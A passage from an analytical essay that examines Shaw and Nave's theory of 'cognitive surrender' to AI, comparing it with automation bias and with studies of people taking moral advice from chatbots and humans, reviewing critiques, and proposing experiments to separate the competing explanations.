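Shaw and Nave acknowledge automation bias as a forerunner of their theory but consider surrender broader. They use "automation bias" for particular errors in response to automated tools and "surrender" for a general dependence in which people stop deliberating. They also argue that AI takes part in reasoning as a "functional cognitive agent", and that calling it a tool leaves this out.

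Recent descriptions of automation bias make it harder to distinguish from surrender. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research commissioned by several governments, defines the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Users may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. All of this could describe the Wharton participants.

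Other Wharton results also have precedents. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, so sources of help other than AI can also inflate confidence. They also compare the effect of payment in their film experiments to the finding of a study from 2000 that people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for their accuracy.

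Research on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI aids for examining tissue samples, cites one study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied less. The second Wharton experiment seems consistent with these mixed findings, since its 30-second limit did not clearly change how often people followed wrong answers.

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure of automation bias, proposed in 2012, that counts only cases where a person's first judgment was right and they abandoned it for the system's wrong one. Someone who already believed that the ball cost 10 cents would not count. The dermatology study recorded the first answers this measure needs, but the Wharton experiments did not.

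Shaw and Nave's definition of System 3 makes surrender harder to distinguish from automation bias. It includes recommender systems and rule-based algorithms, so an automated cockpit aid might qualify as well as a chatbot. Automation bias would then be one form of surrender, and the theory would give no reason to expect people to treat chatbots differently from older machines.

Research on learning offers some support for a real difference. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI on math problems spent less time studying and retained less. It uses Shaw and Nave's distinction to explain why calculators, spreadsheets and search engines did not have this effect. A student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can make that decision and do the arithmetic.

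This plausibly explains why chatbots can damage learning more than calculators do. But a student who copies from a classmate or from the back of the book also skips the reasoning, and presumably learns less too. It would therefore be more useful to compare chatbots with other sources of complete answers. If copying from a classmate has the same effect, skipping the practice explains the damage without a third system of thought.

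### Moral advice from people and chatbots

If people are especially ready to surrender to AI, they should follow a chatbot more readily than a person who gives the same advice. The investment experiments found no overall difference between the two. Studies of moral advice have reached similar results, and they are useful here because nobody can check the answer to a moral dilemma by arithmetic.

Dimant's *On the Limits of Moral Surrender to AI* (2026), which Marcoccia and colleagues cite alongside the Wharton paper, applies the idea of surrender to moral questions. An earlier paper on why people accept a chatbot's moral advice, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that people did not follow advice more readily when it came with reasons.

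Giving reasons for the advice made no difference, whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or to a moral adviser. The chatbot result alone looks like surrender, since people who weigh an argument should care whether there is one. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice from either source gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. In their view, chatbots worsen a problem that already existed, because their advice is so easy to get.

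In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish being convinced by an AI's reasons from deferring to the AI. They think the difference matters because people who are convinced can gain understanding, whereas people who defer may lose it. In their first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much in everyday moral dilemmas.

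In the donation experiment by Maier, Cheung and colleagues, the ratings were reversed. People found chatbots more trustworthy than humans, but again the source made no detectable difference to their decisions. Neither result suggests that people follow a chatbot because they think especially highly of AI.

In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice from an AI and from a human on everyday dilemmas and on sacrificial ones, which ask whether to harm one person to save others. When both advisers recommended the same option, people mostly took it. When they disagreed, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and the source mattered little. Wolff concludes that people use both AI and human advice mainly as a shortcut.

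In another of Wolff's studies, people made a decision, received advice and then decided again. They became much more likely to change their minds when the advice opposed their first choice, and AI and human advice had comparable effects. Recording the first decision rules out that people followed the advice only because they already agreed with it. The result also suggests that people can give up a considered position even when no AI is involved.

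The study by Jones and colleagues is the main exception. Its participants trusted chatbots more than humans, and a good record helped the chatbots more than it helped the humans. But the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well. In one conversation reproduced in the paper, a human adviser defended the correct answer with mistaken reasoning.

### Criticism and replication

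Published academic criticism of Tri-System Theory seems scarce so far. The most detailed critique is a commentary by Shimabukuro, editor of the website ETC Journal, written with help from the AI model Claude. Its main objection is that Shaw and Nave never show how their theory's predictions differ from those of automation bias. The objection is fair, because the three experiments test whether people consult a chatbot and adopt its answers, and automation bias would also predict that they do.

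Shimabukuro also objects that Shaw and Nave do not isolate the autopilot route. The commentary argues that the puzzles bring a tempting answer to mind as soon as people read them, so nobody could turn to the chatbot without some intuition first. That overstates the problem, because a participant could paste a puzzle into the chat without reading it. But that participant would give the same answer as one who surrendered after a moment's thought, and Shaw and Nave's measure does not distinguish the two. The same difficulty applies to the hybrid routes, including the possibility that long use of AI gradually changes people's intuitions. Testing that possibility would take months rather than a single session.

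Shimabukuro's commentary also claims, mistakenly, that Shaw and Nave never engage with the extended mind thesis. They cite it several times and describe their theory as an extension of it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the thesis in 1998, arguing that something outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's thinking if it plays the same role as a process inside the head. One can still ask whether Shaw and Nave add enough to the thesis to justify a new system.

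Describing AI systems as agents is also open to question. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the tendency to describe AI in human terms and argue that it influences how people understand these systems and what roles they give them. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term does not imply human-like intentions or moral responsibility.

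The term "agentic tool" would cover most of what Shaw and Nave need from "System 3". The Wharton chatbot had even less independence than an agentic tool on the puzzles, since hidden instructions fixed its answer to each one. If participants surrendered, it was to the appearance of artificial reasoning, and an answer written by a researcher might have swayed them just as much.

No other group appears to have repeated the Wharton experiments with the same puzzles and hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave found a consistent gap between accurate and faulty trials across their three experiments, with Cohen's h values of 0.83, 0.86 and 0.78 after they added the small online sample to the first. A chance result is therefore very unlikely, but the same researchers ran all three experiments with the same type of puzzle.

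The experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Marcoccia and colleagues come closest to independent replications. Using different questions and chatbots, both groups confirmed that people often follow a chatbot's wrong answers. Their results are good evidence that people do this, but not that Tri-System Theory explains why.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Researchers could get further by keeping the puzzles and the wrong answers the same and changing what participants know about them. The table gives a reading of what each explanation would predict:

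| Change to the experiment | Surrender specific to AI | Sensible trust | Automation bias | Ordinary advice-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute the same wrong answer to a chatbot, an older computer program or a human tutor | People follow the chatbot most | People follow whichever source they believe is most accurate | People follow both machines more than the tutor | People follow all three about equally |
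| Tell people that the source is right 50 percent of the time instead of 90 | Following changes little | Following falls sharply, at least when checking is easy | Following falls too little | Following falls too little |

The older program is the most important addition because it would test whether chatbots have an influence that other automated aids lack. Shaw and Nave would first have to say whether they count such a program as part of System 3. If they do, a difference in influence between the program and the chatbot would be as hard to explain with their theory as with automation bias.

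Changing the source would still not show whether people had thought about the answer. To find out, researchers could ask participants to explain one of their answers, or give them a similar puzzle to solve without the chatbot. People who had followed the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing should be able to repeat it, and would probably make the same mistake on the new puzzle, while people who had only copied the number would have little to repeat. Researchers would have to surprise participants with the request after the last puzzle, since people who expect to explain their answers are likely to think harder about them.
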